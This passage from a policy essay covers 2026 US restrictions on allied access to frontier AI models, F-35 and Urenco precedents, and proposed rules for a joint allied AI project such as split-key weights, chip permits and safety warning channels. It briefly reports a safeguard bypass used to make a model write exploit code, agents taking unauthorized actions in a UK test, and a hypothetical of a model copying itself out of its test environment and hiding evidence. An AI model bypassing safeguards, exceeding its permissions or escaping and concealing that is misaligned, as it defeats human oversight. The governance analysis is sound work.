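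METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot study inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, disclosed whether the companies had held back anything important to its conclusions. AISI could publish a similar statement with each test, listing what it asked to see, what it received and how long it had. If a company then cut AISI's access after a critical report, the next statement would show it.

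## How did the United States treat allied access to its models in 2026?

In 2026 the main threat to allied access came from the American government, rather than from companies cutting off evaluators after critical reports. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two new models, but Washington withdrew the order after 18 days. In September the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, and it reportedly dropped the request in October. Allies had no formal part in any of these decisions.

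### Who could use Mythos before June

In April, Anthropic gave selected companies and agencies access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it at first. European Union institutions openly demanded access. European banks and power companies use much of the same software as American ones, so a flaw that Mythos could find in American systems was probably present in European systems too.

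In early June Anthropic partly met these demands. It extended the preview to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, according to MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries*. It also offered the EU access after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

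On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The review was voluntary, and lobbying had reportedly shortened the maximum from 90 days.

### The order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to trusted Glasswing partners.

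On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either of two Anthropic models. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

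In 2026, the United States restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) calls this the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Lutnick made no exception for allies, so a British hospital needed the same license as a Russian one.

His stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not describe the evidence. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that his letter lacked specific details.

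Amazon had raised the alarm after its researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Officials thought Anthropic had not responded seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

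Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the exploit code. If these results are right, the order did little to keep this ability from Chinese intelligence. Anthropic was defending its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the administration to lift the restrictions. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Officials may still have had reason to worry, since the model was three days old and the same trick might have unlocked something worse.

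AISI had also tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so the Commerce Department could have asked the British testers how serious the problem was, but there is no public sign that it did.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a license for certain exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule on exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

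Neither fits well. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but Lutnick's restriction covered the whole world. More fundamentally, someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives the weights. The department had advised companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill that would let the department control such access.

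The department could argue that access to a model amounts to a transfer because foreign developers can copy much of the model's ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the export rules do not treat a similar case as an export. Under those rules, a foreigner in the United States can be given a finished program without an export taking place, even though a skilled engineer could laboriously work out the source code from it.

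On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the order a week later, so its legal theory went largely untested and the department could use it again.

These doubts concern people who send prompts to a model. According to the Harvard essay, giving someone the weights probably does count as releasing technology. The American government would therefore have a stronger legal case for stopping a project that stored weights in several countries than for cutting off partners who used a model on American servers. A coalition that wanted to place weights abroad would be wise to get an exemption from Congress first.

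### What happened to foreign staff

Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt, but the June order covered British engineers on temporary visas, who could no longer legally use a model they might have helped to build.

Anthropic's customers had the same problem with their own employees. Greenberg Traurig advised them in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to check any internal tool that sent requests to Claude automatically, because foreign staff might be using the model indirectly through it.

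On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and foreign staff at approved organizations, but only for Mythos 5. On June 30 he dropped the license requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

An allied laboratory would be more vulnerable to such an order than Anthropic was, because people from partner countries might make up half its staff. Vetting would not have protected them, because Lutnick's order treated an engineer with a British security clearance like any other foreigner and had no exemption for approved organizations like the one under AUKUS.

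### "Trusted partners" at Évian

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Évian-les-Bains, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner on June 15, several delegations discussed wider access with American officials, mainly Lutnick. Under one plan, select "trusted partners" could use advanced American models. These partners could be countries or companies, according to diplomatic sources cited in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. A White House official said that the president's team had an open line of communication with allies, but made no promises.

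At a closed lunch on June 17, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI, much as Amodei had proposed in writing that month. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international forum for testing. Canada supported the coalition, but nobody made a binding commitment, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). The timing was awkward because the United States had just cut off its allies. The cutoff may also have helped the proposal by showing allies how little protection they had without an agreement.

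The US government first applied the phrase "trusted partners" to American organizations. On June 26 Lutnick let the organizations on his list use Mythos 5 again and reserved the right to change the list "at any time." The list had more than 100 names, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), and Chatham House reports that all of them were American. Only a day earlier, US officials had announced new initiatives to expand Pax Silica, their partnership with allies on AI supply chains, according to *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026).

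OpenAI, like Anthropic, was under pressure. Also on June 26, it said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls four days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to actively look for security risks, report malicious activity to the American government and work with it on protocols for future models. According to DW, Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic also trained a new safety filter that blocks more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, but the filter also causes more harmless requests to be refused.

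Lutnick credited Anthropic's cooperation, and the published terms do not mention the allies' requests at Évian. Those requests may have helped in private, but the order in which users regained access suggests that allies were not a priority.

| User | Model | Access returned |
|---|---|---|
| Approved American organizations | Mythos 5 | June 26 |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Mythos 5 | June 26 |
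| The public worldwide | Fable 5 | July 1 |
| AISI | Mythos 5 | By July 25 |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Mythos 5 | September 10 |

The date for AISI is the start of the test in which agents took unauthorized actions, described in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI may have regained access earlier. ENISA began testing about three months after Anthropic's first offer to the EU, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use.

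### The NATO summit in Ankara

NATO leaders were due to meet in Ankara on July 7 and 8. Stanciuc wrote beforehand that Trump would have unusual leverage there because the United States decided which allies could use the most advanced models, but that the official program would barely mention the subject. European allies were demanding access while building their own defense AI. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that any capability available to adversaries was also available to allies if they moved first. Allies could do that with a restricted American model only if Washington gave them access.

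The US government's control over access seemed to be growing. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for partners using their restricted models. A White House official replied that the government did not approve releases and that companies took part voluntarily. Both accounts could be accurate, because after June companies had good reason to treat government requests as orders.

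### Why AISI lost early access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the Financial Times, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of American organizations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. This suggests that the government had some influence on the decision, which Anthropic has not explained.

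Britain avoided criticizing Anthropic in public. In IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still collaborated closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only a week earlier.

On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

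An American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, as Kelly reported. If so, American testers must have finished with GPT-6 Astra before AISI received it, or somebody made an exception. The policy also looks odd for models that were already on sale, because British customers could use Opus 5.5 while their government waited to test it without safeguards. There was some reason to treat AISI's access differently from a customer's, since AISI often tests models with their safeguards turned off.

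Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called withholding Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. If he is right, the United States was delaying help it could have used. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more such decisions. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and on that view a British-led network of testers could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

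On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give AISI early access. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately comment (Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain, which was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation.

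AISI's later work supports the Telegraph's report. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, also covers a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2.

The reversal came 17 days after Politico's story and 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released the next version in November. A delay that diplomats would consider short can therefore use up much of the time when testing a new model is most useful.

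### Two agreements in November

In November the United States and nine partners signed a Pax Silica declaration on AI supply chains. Cooperating on supply chains is sensible because they are the part of AI in which allies have the most to offer. But the declaration is a political statement, so allies could not use it to enforce a right of access to a model.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dated November 9, deals more directly with testing. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, Anthropic and OpenAI. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate," but set no deadlines. The United States did not sign. Anthropic had made a similar promise at Bletchley Park in 2023, but AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release. Such promises give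 allies little protection if a company's own government can ask it to wait before sharing a model.

### Faster than 1946 and easier to reverse

Congress took months to pass the McMahon Act and years to loosen it. In 2026 Washington acted and reversed itself within weeks.

| | 1946 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Act of Congress | Letter from the commerce secretary | White House request |
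| Warning to allies | Months of debate | None | None in public |
| What allies lost | Knowledge of how to build weapons and plants | Use of finished models | Early testing |
| Who could reverse it | Congress | The commerce secretary | The White House |
| Time until it eased | Eight years | 14 days for some Americans, 18 for everyone | 17 days after the first report |

Lutnick could impose and lift the order quickly largely because neither step required a vote, and he could reimpose it without one. Allies lost much more in 1946, but they could read the law and plan for a long separation. On June 12, 2026, they could not tell whether they had lost the models for a weekend or permanently.

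Another difference is that Britain had a signed promise of "full collaboration" in 1946, while nobody had promised allied governments that they could use Fable 5. The June order was therefore less of a betrayal, but we also can't infer from the quick reversal how the United States would treat partners to whom it had made a commitment.

### Will allies build their own models?

The case for allies building a separate model is that Washington can revoke their access to American ones overnight. In a national security memorandum, the American government insisted that no supplier should be able to disable an AI system on which its own forces depend. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the government then compelled Anthropic to do this to allied governments. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British think tank RUSI, warns that the June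 order may be only the beginning of such controls.

A more charitable explanation is that Washington was protecting its own systems first. It had good reason to, since Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours in a government test, according to Stanciuc. The first organizations to regain access to Mythos 5 included operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. This explanation fits the September request well, since officials wanted AISI to wait for American testers and then relented. It does not explain Lutnick's June order well, because that order led Anthropic to shut out American defenders too and covered Fable 5, which hundreds of millions of people could use.

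Distrust of Washington does not by itself mean that allies should build a frontier model. As an invented example, suppose a national program costs $10 billion a year and losing access costs an ally $100 million a day. An 18-day interruption would cost $1.8 billion, so it would take six of them in a year to justify the program. A year-long cut-off would cost $36.5 billion, so a 28 percent chance of one would be enough. In this example, a short interruption matters mainly as evidence of how likely a long one is.

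The quick reversals should slightly lower an ally's estimate of that chance, but Lutnick's right to reimpose the controls should raise it. Allies can also protect themselves more cheaply than by building their own program. They can pay for models from two companies, although in June the government restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI. Or they can fall back on open-weight models, and Chatham House notes that some countries already prefer Chinese ones.

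There is little evidence so far that the events of 2026 made any ally start a frontier program. European governments were already building defense AI, and Abecassis and colleagues had proposed their bridge-power partnership in 2025. American restrictions probably strengthened plans that already existed, as they did with the British bomb. The restrictions may have a larger effect on what allies demand before joining an American project, because a government that lost access to Fable 5 will want a guarantee of access that does not depend on the commerce secretary.

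## Which rules could keep a shared project disciplined?

Guaranteed access would protect an ally from a sudden cut-off, but not from leaks or a careless laboratory. A coalition would need rules against all three, and some of those rules interfere with others. The F-35 fighter shows how several of them work in practice, because the United States has shared it with allies for more than twenty years while withholding its most sensitive parts.

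### What the F-35 partners paid for

The American company Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 stealth fighter for the US armed forces and their allies. Eight allies joined its development, which reduced American costs and helped secure export sales. According to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024), countries that paid more had more influence over the design and more access to the technology.

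| Level | Partners | Contribution to development |
|---|---|---|
| I | Britain | $2 billion |
| II | Italy, Netherlands | $1 billion and $800 million |
| III | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway, Turkey | $125 million to $175 million each |

In a joint aircraft program, tiers based on payment discourage free-riding, in which a country pays little and expects the same rights as everyone else. But while a country's payment shows how much it wants the aircraft, it doesn't show how well the country keeps secrets. An AI coalition could base votes on payment and access to secrets on security, though rich members with weak security would object.

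F-35 partners could not buy the jet's source code, the human-readable form of its software, at any level of participation. Britain had disputed American limits on the technology since 2005 and reached an agreement in August 2006, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program*. But in November 2009 a Pentagon official told Reuters that no partner would get the code. The Aviationist's *F-35 JSF not an open source platform* (2009) reported that an American facility would instead write the upgrades partners needed.

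One observer quoted in *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) thought the Americans were worried about people from other European countries who worked for the British. Britain had threatened to leave, but it had already invested heavily and wanted the US Senate to approve a treaty on defense trade. The US refusal to share the code strained trust but did not end the partnership. It also kept the code out of eight more countries, but left those countries dependent on the United States to change the software.

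### How F-35 data leaked anyway

Keeping the source code at home did not protect other F-35 data. In 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers had copied several terabytes of design data from contractors' computers. In July 2016 hackers broke into an Australian engineering firm four levels down the subcontracting chain and took about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35, other military aircraft and Australian warships.

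A hacked Australian defence firm had one IT employee and used the same administrator password on every machine, according to iTnews' *Hacked Aussie Defence firm lost fighter jet, bomb, ship plans*. The firm had passed the American vetting scheme for military suppliers, which an Australian intelligence official described as not particularly thorough.

ARN's *Aussie contractor hack saw Joint Strike Fighter plans stolen* reports that an Australian minister said the stolen data was commercial and not classified. If the minister was right, tiered sharing limited the damage, because the firm could lose only what it held. Australia kept its place in the program after the theft, and by 2023 a company there was investing $107 million in a factory for the F-35's stealth coatings.

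### What happened when Turkey was expelled

Turkey lost its place in the F-35 program in July 2019, after it accepted the first parts of the S-400, a Russian air defense system. American officials feared that an S-400 operating near F-35s would help Russia learn to detect them. According to Marine Corps Times' *Turkey officially kicked out of F-35 program* (2019), Washington gave Turkish staff two weeks to leave the United States. It also refused to let the four jets Turkey already owned leave the country.

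The Pentagon said the other F-35 partners were "aligned" with the decision to remove Turkey, according to Israel Hayom's *US boots Turkey off F-35 program over Russian missile deal* (2019). Turkey called the decision unfair and unilateral. The Turkish Foreign Ministry complained in its *Press Release Regarding the U.S.’s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019) that Washington had never answered Turkey's proposal for a working group that included NATO.

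The United States could not remove Turkey from the supply chain as quickly. Turkish factories made more than 900 parts and were the only source of about 400 of them, according to the US Defense Department. *US to Keep Buying F-35 Parts From Turkey, Despite Purchase Ban* (2020) reports that the Pentagon had planned to stop buying Turkish parts by March 2020, but later decided to continue through 2022 to keep production going. The Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million moving the work.

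Expelling Turkey from the F-35 program kept the jet away from Turkey's Russian S-400 system, but Turkey did not agree to give up the system for years afterward. Newdick (2026), in *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*, reports that President Trump announced on December 1, 2026, that Turkey had agreed to give it up. Nobody has said who will receive the system or when. Meanwhile, Turkey has agreed to buy 20 Eurofighter Typhoons and is developing its own stealth fighter.

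An AI coalition could make it easier to expel a member by having at least two suppliers for everything it needs. But an ally such as the Netherlands gets its bargaining power from being the only supplier of something. Requiring two suppliers would therefore make the project more resilient while also making it easier for Washington to ignore its partners.

### Sealed sharing

Sealed sharing lets partners use a technology but hides how all of it works. This is meant to stop them from making it themselves or passing the design on. Sealed sharing goes further than the United States did with the F-35, when it withheld one part from its partners.

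Urenco, the company whose centrifuge designs Khan stole, later made such an arrangement with France. In 2006 the French nuclear company Areva bought half of ETC, the Urenco subsidiary that designs and makes centrifuges. ETC owns and controls all the classified know-how behind the machines, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). Areva and Urenco run their own enrichment plants and compete for customers, but both get their centrifuges only from ETC, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Areva could therefore run a plant in southern France without learning how to build its centrifuges.

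France and the three Urenco governments signed a treaty to let Areva use Urenco's centrifuge process. Its preamble, published by the UK government, states that Areva intended to use the process for purposes other than weapons. The arrangement left France dependent on one supplier for a plant worth about €3 billion. This was a fairly easy case because France already had nuclear weapons and little reason to take a centrifuge apart. A country that wanted a bomb might do so.

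The AI counterpart is to give the partner access to a model without its weights, so that the partner cannot take the model apart. The project would still have to watch for patterns of requests that suggest distillation.

Sealed sharing, in which partners can only send requests to a model, makes it harder for them to check its safety. They can discover that the model gives dangerous answers, but they can't see what it does with its safeguards off or whether the developer ignored a warning during training. The partners could send inspectors to the developer's site to run their own tests and read the training records. The inspectors would take home only their findings.

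Suppose the developer's own tests would miss a dangerous fault 30 percent of the time. Partners with ordinary access who caught half of those misses would cut the chance to 15 percent, and on-site inspectors who caught four-fifths would cut it to 6 percent. But ten inspectors, each with a 0.1 percent chance of leaking a method in a year, would add a leak risk of about 1 percent a year. If one model a year has such a fault, the inspectors are worth admitting unless a leak would do more than about nine times as much harm as a missed fault.

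These numbers are invented, and a company might well think its methods are worth that much. The company would object that inspectors can remember what they read even if they copy nothing. The project could limit this risk by showing each inspector only part of the training method, but then no inspector could judge the whole.

### One site or several?

Each extra site with a full copy of the weights gives thieves another target, but a single site lets the host country take control of everything. The other partners could then lose access even to what they own, as Turkey did when the United States refused to deliver F-35 jets that Turkey had bought.

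Forethought proposes splitting the data centers between countries, which protects the allies better than Belfield's proposal of a few guarded American sites. But splitting them costs more, partly because electricity is generally cheaper in the United States than in the other likely founding countries, and American officials would object to having less control.

A compromise is to keep the working copy of the model at one site and store an encrypted backup in another country, with no country holding the whole key. A thief could not read the backup. If the host seized the working copy, the other members could unlock the backup, so the host would not gain a monopoly as long as the others had enough chips elsewhere to run the model.

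This would not prevent the seizure itself, and sending the backup abroad might need an exemption from American export law.

### Locks that need several keys

The project would encrypt the model weights with a short key and divide the key among its members, so that no government could unlock the weights alone. Cryptographers have known how to split a key this way since the 1970s.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. The project picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

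*y* = 7 + 3*x*.

One country gets the point (1, 10), another gets (2, 13) and the third gets (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, the key. A single point doesn't reveal the key, because a line through it could cross the axis at any value. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock.

If six of nine founders must agree, as MacAskill proposes, the line becomes a curve that takes six points to determine. In general, if *k* of *n* members must agree, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block the decision. Four founders could therefore keep the model locked. If three founders lost their shares, the other six could still unlock it.

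The mathematics for splitting a model's weights is mature, but the hardware for protecting them is not. Split weights are still exposed while the model runs, and whoever controls the building can tamper with the chips. Researchers with physical access to protected processors have repeatedly extracted secrets from them.

The partners could also use chips that run a large job only with a current permit from several countries. If each permit lasted 30 days, a training run would stop unless the partners renewed its permit. This protects them better than a kill switch, which somebody has to reach in time. But an attacker who blocked the permits could halt the project. Armed forces would also object to any lock that let a foreign government switch off a model they relied on.

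Such permits are still mostly a proposal. Finke describes plans in which countries hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, but assumes that a treaty would have to work without them. Belfield puts features built into chips in the third phase of a chip agreement, after a registry and random audits. The chips already in American data centers would not have the locks. A coalition that started soon would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors and records of computing use.

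Belfield describes a check in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A late reply suggests that a chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

### Vetting suppliers and equipment

Common vetting is meant to stop spies from entering through the least careful member. AUKUS makes comparable export controls a condition of easier trade, but the Australian theft shows that a coalition also has to check small suppliers. The coalition could limit sensitive work to two levels of subcontracting and inspect each firm's computers. Small firms would object because they can't afford a security team, and the project would pay more if only large companies could compete.

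Vetting would also have to cover the surroundings in which members keep the technology. In 2021 President Biden paused a sale of F-35s to the United Arab Emirates because of the country's contract with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. The Congressional Research Service also cites a report that American officials pressed Switzerland to improve security around an air base, partly by building screens to block photographers.

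An AI coalition could ban a list of foreign equipment from any network connected to the project. Agreeing on the list before members paid would be fairer, but they would have to keep updating it because new disputes could arise after they joined. Turkey joined the F-35 program in 2002, long before the dispute over Russian missiles.

### A safety channel that stays open

Strict compartments reduce leaks, but they also slow warnings. An unnamed partner organization knew about the Australian theft in July 2016, the month it happened, but legal and regulatory procedures kept it from telling Australia until November. When officials then visited the firm, its staff suspected a scam. They called two official hotlines, where nobody knew about the visit, and were told at both that their suspicion was right.

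If a warning about a stolen method took four months to reach the other partners, a rival might have used the method by then. The best Chinese open-weight model currently lags the best American one by less than four months.

A safety channel would give staff permission in advance to send warnings. Hastings-Woodhouse's model is CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. Any official could write a message, and the system delivered it to everyone on its distribution list at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

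The proposal is for a purely American project, in which staff would report test results at three times:

- **At regular intervals**, such as every quarter.
- **After a set increase in training**, measured in computing power and adjusted for better algorithms.
- **When a model shows a listed ability**, such as escaping human control.

The threshold for a report would be lower than the threshold for a pause, so leaders would have time to act. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case without naming them, and the project would have to resolve the complaint rather than just record it.

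In a coalition, each warning would go to every partner's safety officers at the same time. It would describe what the model did, how serious it was and what to do next, but not how the developer trained the model. Every site would also need a contact whom outsiders could verify, to avoid the confusion at the Australian firm.

The channel for warnings about models should stay open when other sharing stops. If the United States suspended a partner's access, the two governments would still warn each other about models either was running. In June 2026, such a channel could have given the Commerce Department AISI's test results before the department issued its order.

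Intelligence agencies would object that a warning can tell an attacker which model to steal or which software to attack. Governments might also disguise ordinary spying as questions about safety. A small panel could review disputed messages, but only after they were sent, to avoid further delay. The project would also have to protect members who promptly reported their own accidents, so that members had less reason to hide them.

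### How long should leaving take?

An exit rule has to keep a departing member from taking new secrets and give everyone time to adjust. Finke's survey of arms control and environmental treaties shows how much notice periods vary.

| Treaty | Notice required |
|---|---|
| New START; Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 | 6 months |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 1 year, after an initial 3 years |
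| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 1 year, with no exit during an armed conflict |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years, after an initial period of about 14 |

Finke recommends a four-month notice period for an AI treaty, which is shorter than the notice in most of the 86 agreements other researchers examined. Four months suits a treaty that only limits training, but a joint project may need longer because a hospital or ministry might have built its work around a shared model. The Pentagon planned to replace Turkish suppliers in eight months and needed longer.

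A better rule would end a departing member's rights and obligations on different dates. The member would lose access to new secrets the day it gave notice, but could use the finished model for another year and would still owe any money it had promised. A Canadian official told Parliament that leaving the F-35 program would be neither automatic nor free, according to openparliament.ca. Canada had promised $550 million and would have had to negotiate how much it still owed.

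The members could instead sign a treaty with no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally can't leave such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Omitting the clause would make a coalition more stable, but it would also take away the allies' ability to threaten to leave.

Members might also remove a partner by ending the shared agreement and signing a new one without it. In April 2021 the United States notified Turkey that it had ended the F-35 partners' 2006 memorandum. The remaining partners signed a new one without Turkey, according to Duvar English's *US officially notifies Turkey of removal from F-35 program*. An AI treaty would need to specify who keeps the weights and data centers if most members close the old project and start another.

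### Why legislatures should approve the rules

The wartime promises to Britain did not bind Congress, which had never approved them. A law would be harder to disregard. For example, Congress has barred F-35 transfers to Turkey as long as Turkey has the S-400, so Trump's announcement was not enough to restore the country's eligibility. The State Department told Newdick that the American position had not changed.

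A law could protect access in the same way, by letting cleared staff from member countries use the project's models and forbidding a commerce secretary from cutting them off without notice. The F-35 program has a weaker protection. A State Department authorization lets sales to partner governments go ahead without congressional review, but the executive branch could presumably withdraw that authorization.

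Ratification is slow and public, and any legislature might demand changes. Presidents would object to giving up the power to act quickly. Congress could also repeal the law later, but allies would at least have advance notice of the debate.

### A set of rules for four countries

Suppose the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands decided to train a frontier model together. They could adopt these rules:

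1. **Law:** All four legislatures approve the treaty. Congress exempts cleared staff and the encrypted backup from export controls.
2. **Site:** The project trains its model at one American site, which must meet RAND's SL4 before the first run. Britain stores the backup and has enough chips to run it.
3. **Access:** Members use the model remotely. Each sends ten inspectors to the site, and they take home only findings.
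4. **Approval:** Three of the four must renew permission for training and experiments every 30 days. Three must also agree to unlock the backup.
5. **Vetting:** Members inspect each other's vetting every year and allow no more than two levels of subcontracting for sensitive work.
6. **Warnings:** Safety findings reach all four within a day, even if a member is suspended or has given notice.
7. **Exit:** A member that gives notice loses new secrets at once but keeps the finished model for a year.

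The approval rule covers the total computing power for experiments, because much of the progress now comes from many small ones. It also lets any two members stop the work.

Suppose a British inspector finds the model copying itself out of its test environment and hiding the evidence. The warning reaches all four governments by the next day, and Britain and the Netherlands refuse to renew permission. The United States wants to continue because it believes a Chinese developer is three months behind.

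The rules would most likely fail at this point, because the United States controls the building, the guards and the electricity. It could keep training if the chip locks did not work, or try to copy the weights to chips without locks if they did. The Netherlands could stop selling chipmaking machines, but that would not affect this month's run.

Japan would then have the deciding vote on the backup. Without Japan, Britain and the Netherlands could refuse permission for the run but could not unlock the backup. Japan relies on American protection against China, so it might well side with Washington, leaving Britain with a stored model it could not use.

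The members could prepare by pausing a small, unimportant training run in the first year as a drill. They would learn whether the chips stopped and whether officials obeyed the rule, but not whether the US government would obey it when it thought that stopping could make it lose the race.
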